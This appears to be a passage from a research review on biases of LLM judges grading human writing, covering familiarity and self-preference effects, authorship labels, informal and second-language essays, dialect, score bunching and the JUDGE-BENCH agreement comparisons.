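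Stureborg and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to summaries of more predictable news articles, although it was supposed to grade only the summaries. Articles whose summaries it rated 5 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 6.51, and those whose summaries it rated 2 had a mean of 8.32. The experts' scores did not follow this trend, as they should have if the less predictable articles were simply harder to summarise well. If the same bias affects essay marking, an unusual source text or question could lower a pupil's mark.

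A penalty for unusual wording could spread across criteria if a judge scores them all in a single response. When GPT-4 scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance this way, its consistency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. A pupil who loses marks for odd phrasing on one criterion might therefore lose them on the next, even if the rubric treats the two as separate.

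### Chatbot answers and self-preference

Researchers soon used this idea to explain another problem, self-preference. A model's own outputs tend to be predictable to it, so a judge that favours predictable text will seem to favour itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation with 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, in each of which a visitor had voted between two models' answers. Eight of the models that had answered questions in the dataset also served as judges, comparing each pair of answers in both orders.

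Their measure of self-preference asks whether a judge agrees with people equally often when they vote for its answer and when they vote against it. For pairs in which the judge wrote one of the two answers, it is the difference between two agreement rates:

Bias = P(judge agrees | people preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees | people preferred the other answer)

A value of 0 means no self-preference, and a negative value means that the judge underrates its own answers.

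People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is GPT-4's bias, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models from 2023, came next, while three other models had slightly negative values. GPT-4's answers won 88% of the votes in these pairs, so some of its apparent bias may reflect answers that really were better, which a later section discusses.

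To test the role of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers to each question and grouped pairs with similar differences in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose answer A with how often people did. If, for example, people chose the more predictable answer in 60% of pairs and the judge chose it in 75%, the extra 15 points would suggest familiarity bias. Comparing the judge with people accounts for the possibility that predictable answers are often better.

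Both sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. These four judges also chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers with a similar perplexity difference. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because LLMs prefer familiar text.

The researchers could not run this comparison on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo because they could not obtain perplexities from either. The test of what causes self-preference therefore leaves out the judge with by far the strongest self-preference. To help fill the gap, they added several Llama models, which also followed perplexity more closely than people did. But the dataset contained no answers by those models with human votes, so the researchers could not measure the models' self-preference.

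The researchers also describe a different possible cause in GPT-4's case. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave one straight away, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer, perhaps because the disclaimer followed the rules GPT-4 had been trained on. Such a preference concerns what a good answer should contain and might have little to do with the answer's perplexity.

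The size of the difference between LLM judges and people is hard to interpret, because each human preference was one website visitor's vote, and careless votes pull the human result in every group towards 50%. A more consistent judge with the same preferences would then appear to respond more strongly to perplexity. This may not explain the results for small models like Vicuna-7B, which are inconsistent themselves.

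### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

Research suggests that familiarity probably explains part of self-preference, but not all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied judges' preference for text from their own model family (models from the same developer), which was more predictable to them. Controlling for how likely the judge found each text reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%. The study warns against reading this as the share of the preference that familiarity causes. Coefficients in this kind of statistical model can change when a variable is added even without a causal effect, and the texts that a judge finds easy to predict may also be better.

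*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided the problem of quality by using tasks with objective answers. In LiveCodeBench, models write programs that must pass a series of tests, and in IFEval they follow instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an output that had failed. They divided a judge's error rate on its own failures by its average error rate on unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The most extreme case was GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, a ratio of about 20.

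If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues checked this for nine open-weight judges, using the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity under each judge.

| Benchmark | Ratio among the most predictable outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
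| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference clearly persisted only for computer programs. Even there, familiarity could explain part of it, because a judge's own outputs may still have been the more predictable ones within that quarter. The result for HealthBench, where the outputs are prose, is less informative than it looks, because these nine judges showed little self-preference on it to begin with (their overall ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.16). GPT-5 had the highest ratio on HealthBench as well, but the researchers could not measure its perplexity.

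The same study found that whether a judge recognised a program as its own was a better predictor than perplexity. The ratio was 1.88 when the nine judges correctly identified a program as their own and 0.72 when they did not. A judge may recognise its own style and respond to that, regardless of how probable each word is.

Many judges prefer answers in English to answers in other languages, and English is also more predictable to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this predictability explains the preference. Judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in translation. The difference in log perplexity between the two answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the strength of the judge's preference, so it accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences.

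They then compared two regressions, where y is the judge's preference for the first answer and Δppl is the difference in log perplexity:

y = α₀ + α₁Δppl

y = β₀ + β₁Δppl + Σ γₙ × 1(language = n)

The second equation adds a separate effect for each language. These effects improved the fit, which they would not have done if perplexity explained the whole preference. The improvement was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. Perplexity may matter more than these results suggest, because Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase the answers before measuring it, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could weaken the measured relationship. The test is evidence that judges respond to features of wording that perplexity does not capture, but because it used short translated answers, it provides little evidence about which features matter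 in an English essay.

### Changing the label and keeping the text

A more direct way to separate judgment from wording is to keep the text the same and change what the judge is told about its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs select story elements instead of writing text. Each model chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence elements, such as an event or a character, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

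When the judges did not know who had made a selection, most gave their own selections higher average scores. A self-preference of 0.003 points remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The second experiment paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one by another model. The judge saw each selection twice, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. The selection's real source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and most both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

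Perplexity can't explain this effect, since the sentences were identical under both labels. Chae and colleagues also count the blind experiment as evidence against familiarity bias. They argue that each model had characteristic preferences among the story elements, so its own selections should have seemed familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences. If familiarity depends on wording, self-preference should disappear under these conditions, and it did. The blind result is therefore compatible with Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, while the label result shows that judges have at least one other source of bias.

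The effect also appeared with longer texts. In a follow-up, the ten models judged 90 machine-written research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility, so general leniency doesn't fully explain the effect.

Labels matter for human writing because a judge may learn who wrote a text from a file name, a title page or the prompt. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested "human" and "LLM" labels on pairs of human-written stories from LitBench. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%, in favour of the story labelled as human. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found attribution bias in both people and AI models judging literary style. The AI models' bias persisted when the label read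 "written by an award-winning AI". Telling a judge that a person wrote an essay could therefore raise the essay's score, while familiarity bias would lower it.

The size and direction of a label's effect can depend on the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored one document 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored another document 0.28 lower under a rival's label. The pattern was similar for human and machine texts, which suggests that human writing is not unusually sensitive to labels. Most essay-marking systems can avoid label effects by removing authors' names, but this does not change an essay's perplexity.

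### From machine text to human prose

Both founding studies of familiarity bias used only machine-generated text. The bias could be stronger or weaker in human-written essays and stories.

Human prose may lie outside the range of perplexity that these studies covered. A judge that prefers slightly more predictable chatbot answers might not keep lowering its score as text becomes several times less predictable, or it might react more strongly to such text because it has seen few graded examples of it. Other human writing, such as a famous story that appeared many times in the judge's pretraining data, can be very easy for the judge to predict. Familiarity bias might therefore help a well-known author and hurt an unknown pupil.

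High perplexity can also mean different things in the two sources. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, the least predictable machine text was often nonsense. Some of the chatbots in the Chatbot Arena data were weak by later standards, so an unlikely word in one of their answers may often have been a mistake. It is reasonable for a judge trained or validated on such answers to treat unpredictability as a fault. In Sui's study of fiction, by contrast, higher uncertainty went with higher quality scores, although the benefit shrank at the extreme. A judge that applies the same penalty to a short story creates a criterion mismatch, because it marks down something the criterion may reward.

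Student essays probably fall between these cases. A wrong word and a fresh image can raise perplexity by the same amount, but a teacher would mark down only the wrong word. The average relationship between perplexity and scores could then be correct for a class even if the judge underrates the most inventive writers and overrates those who make the most mistakes.

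## Irregular structure, informal register and second-language writing

Human writing can also be irregular in its organisation, tone and grammar. A pupil may wander from the question and return to it, switch from formal argument to chat, make mistakes or write partly in dialect. Some genres have no fixed form. A diary entry can go from a maths test to a quarrel to supper, connected only by having happened on the same day. The news summaries and chatbot answers in SummEval and MT-Bench presumably contained little such writing.

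### How coherence can turn into formality

In the earlier example of the two letters, the judge marked down the chatty one for coherence. A judge may learn to do this from graded examples. Formal texts often signal their organisation with phrases such as "in contrast" or "for this reason", while informal ones often leave readers to work out the connections. If the coherent texts among the examples were mostly formal, the judge may equate such phrases with coherence. It may also define coherence correctly but apply the standards of the wrong genre, such as by marking down a diary for lacking a thesis and a conclusion.

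Irregular writing sometimes deserves a low mark under the criterion being scored. A misspelling should lower the score for grammar, and an essay that becomes hard to follow should lose marks for coherence. Studies that score each criterion separately are therefore the most useful for identifying criterion mismatches.

### The Korean student study

To test an LLM judge on student writing, Kim and Kim collected 100 texts that 32 Korean students had written without LLMs between the ages of 11 and 19. Of these texts, 63 were in Korean and 37 in English. The researchers sorted them into 15 genres, including book reports, play scripts and letters. GPT-4-Turbo then scored each text from 1 to 5 on five criteria and explained each score, for a total of 500 judgments. The rubrics for fluency and coherence included an instruction to take into account that a Korean student had written the text.

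The students read the scores and feedback on their own texts and marked each judgment as valid, overly critical or overly optimistic. They received $10 for each text they supplied and checked.

| Criterion | Mean score | Valid | Overly critical | Overly optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.24 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Grammaticality | 3.63 | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Consistency | 4.00 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
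| Coherence | 3.77 | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Relevance | 3.89 | 77% | 4% | 19% |

The results varied much more by genre. The table shows the three highest and three lowest figures among genres with more than one text. The percentages match counts of whole texts (one diary in five, for example), and the last column gives 95% intervals calculated from those counts, assuming the texts are independent.

| Genre | Texts | Valid | 95% interval |
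|---|---|---|---|
| Process essay | 4 | 100% | 40–100% |
| Descriptive essay | 22 | 95% | 77–100% |
| Scientific report | 13 | 92% | 64–100% |
| Self-introduction | 2 | 50% | 1–99% |
| Argumentative essay | 11 | 36% | 11–69% |
| Diary | 5 | 20% | 1–72% |

Kim and Kim concluded that the judge worked well on objective writing and poorly on subjective writing. They noticed that students often wrote the subjective texts in an informal tone, and that GPT-4-Turbo criticised this under coherence and consistency, although Kim and Kim thought informality should not affect either criterion.

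For coherence, this is a clear criterion mismatch. The case is weaker for consistency, because the rubric asked whether the text was consistent in style, tone and tense. A diary that is chatty throughout meets that standard, but one that switches between chatty and formal does not, so some of the criticism may have been correct. The students' verdicts fit this distinction, since coherence had the highest share of judgments they considered overly critical, while for consistency they complained more often that the judge had been too generous. Kim and Kim don't count the comments about informality, so the size of the problem is unknown.

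With only five diaries, the 20% figure could easily have been much higher or lower. The result for argumentative essays is more reliable, since its interval does not overlap with the one for descriptive essays. But school arguments usually have a more fixed form than diaries, so a lack of form is unlikely to explain that result. Students may have objected to the judge's opinion of their arguments instead.

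The genre figures may also look worse than they are. Students accepted 84% of judgments on average across the five criteria, but the study does not explain how it combined the five judgments on each text into one verdict. If a text counted as valid only when the student accepted all five, a single disputed score would have made an argumentative essay count as invalid.

The students were also assessing the grading of their own work, yet they called more judgments too optimistic (45) than too critical (35). A more likely problem than resentment of harsh marks is that they saw the judge's score and explanation before giving their own opinion, and a confident explanation may have persuaded some of them. The 93% for fluency is especially easy to overrate because GPT-4-Turbo gave 72 of the 100 texts a 3, and few writers will dispute a middling score.

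The judge did give higher average scores on every criterion to texts from 17- to 19-year-olds than to texts from 11- to 14-year-olds. The difference was 3.95 to 3.24 for coherence, which suggests that the scores reflect some real differences in skill, although the age groups had different assignments. The study had no independent raters and no machine-written texts, so it can't give within-source agreement or an offset gap. (A later section covers human readers' scores for Korean students' essays and LLM essays.)

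### The same essay in a different style

Changing a text's style while keeping its content is a more controlled way to test for a penalty on informality. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with language errors, in slang, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models graded the content of every version from 1 to 10, with instructions in the prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

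| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Language errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, most of the 12 losses were close to zero, and only one was significant. Style may have had more influence on the essay scores because a judge can check whether x = 4 however the pupil explains it, but has no such check for the quality of an argument.

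Llama's deduction for informal language varied little from essay to essay (standard deviation about 0.45 points), so it would distort the ranking mainly in a class where only some pupils write informally.

These results depend on the rewrites preserving the content, which is harder to ensure for an essay than for an equation. Turning a careful argument into slang can remove qualifications that deserved credit. The slang was also heavy (one mathematics answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), so a pupil who only uses contractions would probably lose fewer marks. Still, this is better evidence of a penalty for informality than the Korean study provides, because the judges were explicitly told to ignore style. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

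### Essays by second-language writers

A judge of second-language writing has to count language errors under some criteria and not others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested this with ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by learners of English that human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on each of six traits. Five open-weight models scored the same traits, with either a short prompt that only named them or a longer one that described every score level in detail. The table shows the source offsets of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, and its quadratic weighted kappa with the short prompt.

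| Trait | Offset, short prompt | Offset, detailed prompt | Weighted kappa, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.41 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.28 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.25 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.22 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.20 |

With the short prompt, the model was about a point too harsh on grammar but only slightly too harsh on cohesion, the trait closest to coherence. It therefore did not simply penalize learners' errors again in the cohesion score. The detailed prompt made the cohesion offset more than four times as large. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. If so, a more detailed rubric can make a criterion mismatch worse.

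The model may grade grammar more harshly than human raters because it applies a different standard. The prompt did not mention that the writers were learners, and human raters often adjust their expectations when they know this. A grammar score of 3 could mean "average for a learner" when a rater gives it and "well below a native speaker" when the model does. Kucia and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

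On DREsS, another collection of essays by learners of English, the same model and short prompt gave offsets of −0.50 for language, −0.24 for organisation and +0.18 for content. Agreement was only moderate on all three traits, including content, where the offset was small because the model's errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

Other large studies of second-language essays give mixed results. *Comparing English Essay Scoring* used 1,244 essays by non-native speakers from the Cambridge Learner Corpus. GPT-4o's overall scores correlated at 0.58 with human scores, and the differences between LLM and human scores were systematic, especially at the top and bottom of the scale. Suhan and Wolf (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings*, used 1,908 responses to TOEFL Junior, an ETS test for young learners of English. They prompted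 GPT-4 in two ways and compared its ratings with those of humans and the test's existing scoring program. GPT-4's performance depended on the type of task, the version of the test and the statistic used, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another, even within the same exam.

Some LLM judges agree closely with human raters on second-language writing. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven LLMs score emails written in Chinese by 30 American college students, after showing the models some graded examples. GPT-4o's weighted kappa was 0.86 with one certified rater and 0.90 with the other, while the two raters had a kappa of 0.87 with each other. OpenAI's o1 reached only 0.66 and 0.58, and Gemini 1.5 only 0.44 and 0.46. Thirty emails are too few to rank the models precisely. The short, well-defined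 task and the graded examples probably helped.

### Differences between first languages

A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still treat groups of writers differently. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model fine-tuned on 480 human-scored essays. The test set contained 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages, on eight topics absent from the training data. ETS raters had sorted these essays into low, medium and high bands. The model assigned the same band to 78% of the essays (weighted kappa 0.70), and its accuracy hardly varied by topic.

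Within each band, however, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. When human raters placed an essay in the high band, the model agreed 86% of the time for German speakers but only 52% of the time for Japanese speakers.

The mix of first languages in the training set does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may penalise features of writing that come from certain first languages, or the European speakers' essays may have been better within each band, a difference that three bands are too coarse to show.

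The published figures give some support to the second explanation. Human raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. A group with more high-band essays probably also has more essays near the top of each band. Across the 11 languages, the model's average deviation within bands has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the share of high-band essays. This does not rule out bias, since a judge that marked down features common in the weaker groups' writing could produce the same pattern. The raters' original scores would help decide between the explanations, but the public data contain only the bands.

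An older program, e-rater, erred in the opposite direction. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a 2012 study in which e-rater gave TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some writers had memorised well-organised paragraphs that did not answer the question. Regular structure can therefore also mislead a scorer that rewards an essay's form without checking its relevance.

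### Scores near the middle of the scale

Many judges also avoid very high and very low scores. For a simple model of this, suppose that the judge's score rises by only half a point for each point in the raters' score:

J = 1.5 + 0.5Q

On a scale from 1 to 6, this judge gives a 3 to an essay that the raters score 3, a 4.5 to one they score 6, and a 2 to one they score 1. It ranks essays in the same order as the raters, but its average offset from their scores depends on the class's average score. The offset is 0 for a class with an average of 3 and −1 for a class with an average of 5.

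In Rangel and Davalos's study of 1,000 American school essays, the 18 open-weight models gave a 2, 3 or 4 97% of the time, compared with 85% for the human raters. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that the raters scored 6, and 2.15 to those they scored 1. Part of this gap would occur with any judge, because raters make mistakes, and an essay with a 6 is more likely to have had generous raters. But the models' scores also varied less overall, and the standard deviation of the median model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. Less variation can also lower correlations, an effect called range restriction that the next section explains.

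The models also gave less credit for length than people did. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, compared with 0.42 for the median model. That model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Longer essays may develop their ideas better, but raters may also be rewarding length itself, and Rangel and Davalos note that the models could be closer to what the rubric describes.

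GPT-4o gave top marks even more rarely in a test by Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, which FutureEd describes. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide and 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Human raters awarded 732 scores of 6, and GPT-4o awarded three. Its mean score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the raters.

GPT-4o's average score for Asian American pupils was 3.2, compared with 4.3 from human raters. For white, Black and Hispanic pupils, its averages were each about 0.9 points lower than the human ones. Neither GPT-4o nor the raters had access to the pupils' ethnicity. Asian American pupils had the highest human scores, so a judge that avoids top marks would lower their average more even if it scored equally good essays the same. But such a judge would also lower the averages of white, Black and Hispanic pupils by different amounts if their human averages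 differed. Comparing pupils with the same human score would show whether Asian American pupils still receive an extra penalty.

Bunching can also distort a comparison between human and machine text. If raters prefer one source, a judge with bunched scores will have a lower offset for that source, even if authorship doesn't affect its scores. An offset gap can therefore appear even when the judge has no bias toward machine prose.

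Bunching also occurs outside student writing. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that earlier studies found it mainly in evaluations of summaries, dialogue and chatbot answers. Not every judge bunches its scores. In Hua and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores were slightly more spread out than either human rater's, while Gemini 1.5, which had the lowest agreement, had the narrowest spread.

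The newest models may do better at the extremes, but the evidence is limited. Rangel and Davalos tested four Claude models on 50 of their essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.748 with the human scores, about the same as the 0.745 that other researchers had reported between human raters on this dataset. The 95% interval is 0.59 to 0.85, and a sample of 50 includes very few essays that should score a 1 or a 6.

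### African American English

African American English has its own consistent grammar, so a judge is wrong to treat its features as mistakes. For example, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" leaves out "is" according to a regular rule. Most of the direct evidence on how scoring models respond to the dialect comes from studies of reward models.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. The models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. On average, all 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its translation, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on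 the model.

The results were different for text that people had written. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs, most of them tweets in African American English with a mainstream version by a human translator. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers point out that tweets without a prompt are unlike the texts that reward models normally score. The first test may also have been too severe because it relied on translation programs. Speakers of the dialect rated one program's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward wording may partly explain the models' scores in that test.

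Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems in both varieties of English. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to the standard version of algorithm problems and to the dialect version of logic and planning problems. These differences were all small. When Yang had the models score single words, they gave higher scores to words that appeared only in the dialect texts than to words that appeared only in the standard ones, so they did not penalise dialect words as such.

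The same study measured how predictable the two versions were to nine language models. The dialect version had a higher perplexity for all nine, by a factor of about 1.75 on average, compared with 1.32 between human and machine text in the M4 samples. If reward models simply preferred predictable text, they should have favoured the standard version in every task. An important limit of the test is that only the question was in dialect. The answer, which is where a pupil's essay would go, was the same in both versions.

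Neither study asked a judge to grade essays with a rubric, so a school whose pupils write in African American English has little evidence about the marks a judge would give them. The results on tweets suggest that the school should test a judge on its pupils' own writing rather than on essays machine-translated into the dialect.

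## Agreement with human raters on human and machine text

If a judge misreads slang, dialect or unusual wording, it should also rank human texts less accurately, since only some of them contain these features. It would then agree with human raters less on the ranking of human texts than on the ranking of machine texts. The largest comparison so far found more agreement on human texts, but its human and machine texts came from different tasks.

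### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets of human ratings into JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark of over 70,000 items. They had 11 models, all current in 2024, rate the same items. Where possible, they prompted the models with the raters' original instructions, plus a line asking for an answer from a fixed list without explanation. When a model gave an unusable answer, they replaced it with a random one from the list.

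GPT-4o had the highest average agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 on categories and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ratings, although Llama 3.1 70B matched its kappa. Agreement varied greatly between datasets, with GPT-4o's kappa ranging from −0.24 to 0.84 and its Spearman correlation from 0.17 to 0.82. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably improve agreement, and neither did rewording the prompt or adding examples, which the researchers tried on three datasets.

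Bavaresco and colleagues then compared datasets of human language with datasets of machine-generated text. Every model agreed with human raters more on human language than on machine-generated text, for both categorical and graded ratings. The researchers suggest that the reason is LLMs' bias towards their own output, which earlier work had reported.

This explanation is incomplete, because a bias that raises all machine scores equally leaves their ranking unchanged, as Judge A's constant error did in the earlier example. The bias lowers the correlation only if it is uneven, as when the judge favours one system's outputs, or if it pushes many scores to the top of the scale. Most of the machine text in JUDGE-BENCH also came from older systems, such as GPT-3 and specialised summarisation models, so the judges had few chances to favour their own writing.

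### Different tasks on each side

The appendix to JUDGE-BENCH describes each dataset, which makes it possible to see what the two sides of the comparison contain.

| Text source | Datasets | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| Human | CoLA, CoLA-grammar | Whether a sentence is grammatical, and which constructions it contains |
| Human | ToxicChat | Whether a request to a chatbot is toxic or tries to get round its safety rules |
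| Human | Switchboard, Dailydialog | How plausibly a reply belongs to a conversation |
| Both | Topical Chat, Persona Chat | Qualities of a chat reply, such as naturalness and interest |
| Both | Medical-safety | How serious a medical question is, and how risky the answer |
| Machine | SummEval, NewsRoom, QAGS | Quality or factual consistency of summaries |
| Machine | Four WMT datasets | Quality of translations |
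| Machine | ROSCOE, Inferential strategies | Quality or validity of reasoning |
| Machine | Recipe-generation | Six qualities of a recipe, such as fluency and structure |
| Machine | DICES | Safety of chatbot replies |
| Machine | LLMBar | Which of two answers follows an instruction |

None of the datasets of human text contains essays or stories, and none includes ratings of how well a person writes. The human and machine datasets also share almost no criteria. Bavaresco and colleagues give separate results for eight graded properties. Raters judged acceptability (whether a reply fits the conversation) only on human text, and coherence, consistency, fluency, informativeness, relevance and verbosity only on machine text. They judged only engagingness on both, and every model's ratings of it correlated weakly with people's.

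The DICES dataset has a large effect on the results for categories. In it, people judged whether chatbot replies were safe, and the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" where people said "safe". As a result, GPT-4o had negative kappas on all three parts of the dataset. The raters also agreed only slightly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.14 to 0.16 among the crowdsourced raters. The negative kappas reflect the models' caution about safety more than how they read machine prose.

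The next table averages the published scores for the six models that almost always gave usable answers. It weights each line of the published results equally and excludes the three datasets that mix human and machine text.

| Judge | κ, human | κ, machine | κ, machine without DICES | ρ, human | ρ, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
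| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Command R+ | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

With DICES included, all six models agree with people better on human text than on machine text, as Bavaresco and colleagues report. Without it, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B do better on machine text, and the gap shrinks for the other four. GPT-4o's reversal depends on LLMBar, where it did very well; leaving out that dataset too lowers its average on machine text to 0.41, slightly below its average on human text. The kappa results therefore depend heavily on which tasks are in each group. Some of the models may also have seen the CoLA answers in training, since Bavaresco and colleagues list that dataset as leaked.

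The difference in graded ratings does not depend on DICES, but the human-written text in that comparison comes from only two datasets, Switchboard and Dailydialog, with 100 items each. In both, the task is to judge whether a reply fits a conversation. In one example, a speaker mentions playing ball in college and the other replies, "I also like The Cosby Show". A judge that can spot this mismatch may still grade essays poorly.

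The three mixed datasets could provide a fairer test because they contain human and machine replies to the same kind of prompt, but the published results do not separate the two. JUDGE-BENCH is public, so other researchers could separate them. However, Topical Chat and Persona Chat have only 60 items each, and GPT-4o gave usable answers to only about a third of Medical-safety.

### Who the raters are

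Agreement also depends on how consistent the raters are, since even a perfect judge will have a low correlation with inconsistent ratings. For some datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single rater's scores match the average of all the raters. The table compares these estimates with GPT-4o's correlations for the datasets that have graded ratings and contain only human or only machine text.

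| Dataset | Text source | GPT-4o's ρ | Single rater's ρ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailydialog | Human | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Switchboard | Human | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Recipe-generation | Machine | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| NewsRoom | Machine | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| WMT 2020, Chinese to English | Machine | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| WMT 2020, English to German | Machine | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

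GPT-4o did no better on the human datasets than on the machine ones when measured relative to a single rater. The raters of Dailydialog and Switchboard were unusually consistent, which may explain part of the models' advantage on human text. But comparing models with a single rater is only a rough adjustment, and noisy ratings do not always make a judge look worse. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which correlations appeared inflated when the human raters were very uncertain.

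The raters' expertise also varied. In JUDGE-BENCH, all models correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Non-experts rated both Dailydialog and Switchboard, while professional or semi-professional raters scored the four translation datasets. Rater expertise could therefore explain part of the difference in agreement between human and machine text, or the source of the text could explain part of the difference between experts and non-experts.

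Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, kept the texts the same and found that changing the raters had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The study used the two groups of people who had rated all 1,600 SummEval summaries. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the three experts and 0.04 with the five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings as badly as the judge did.

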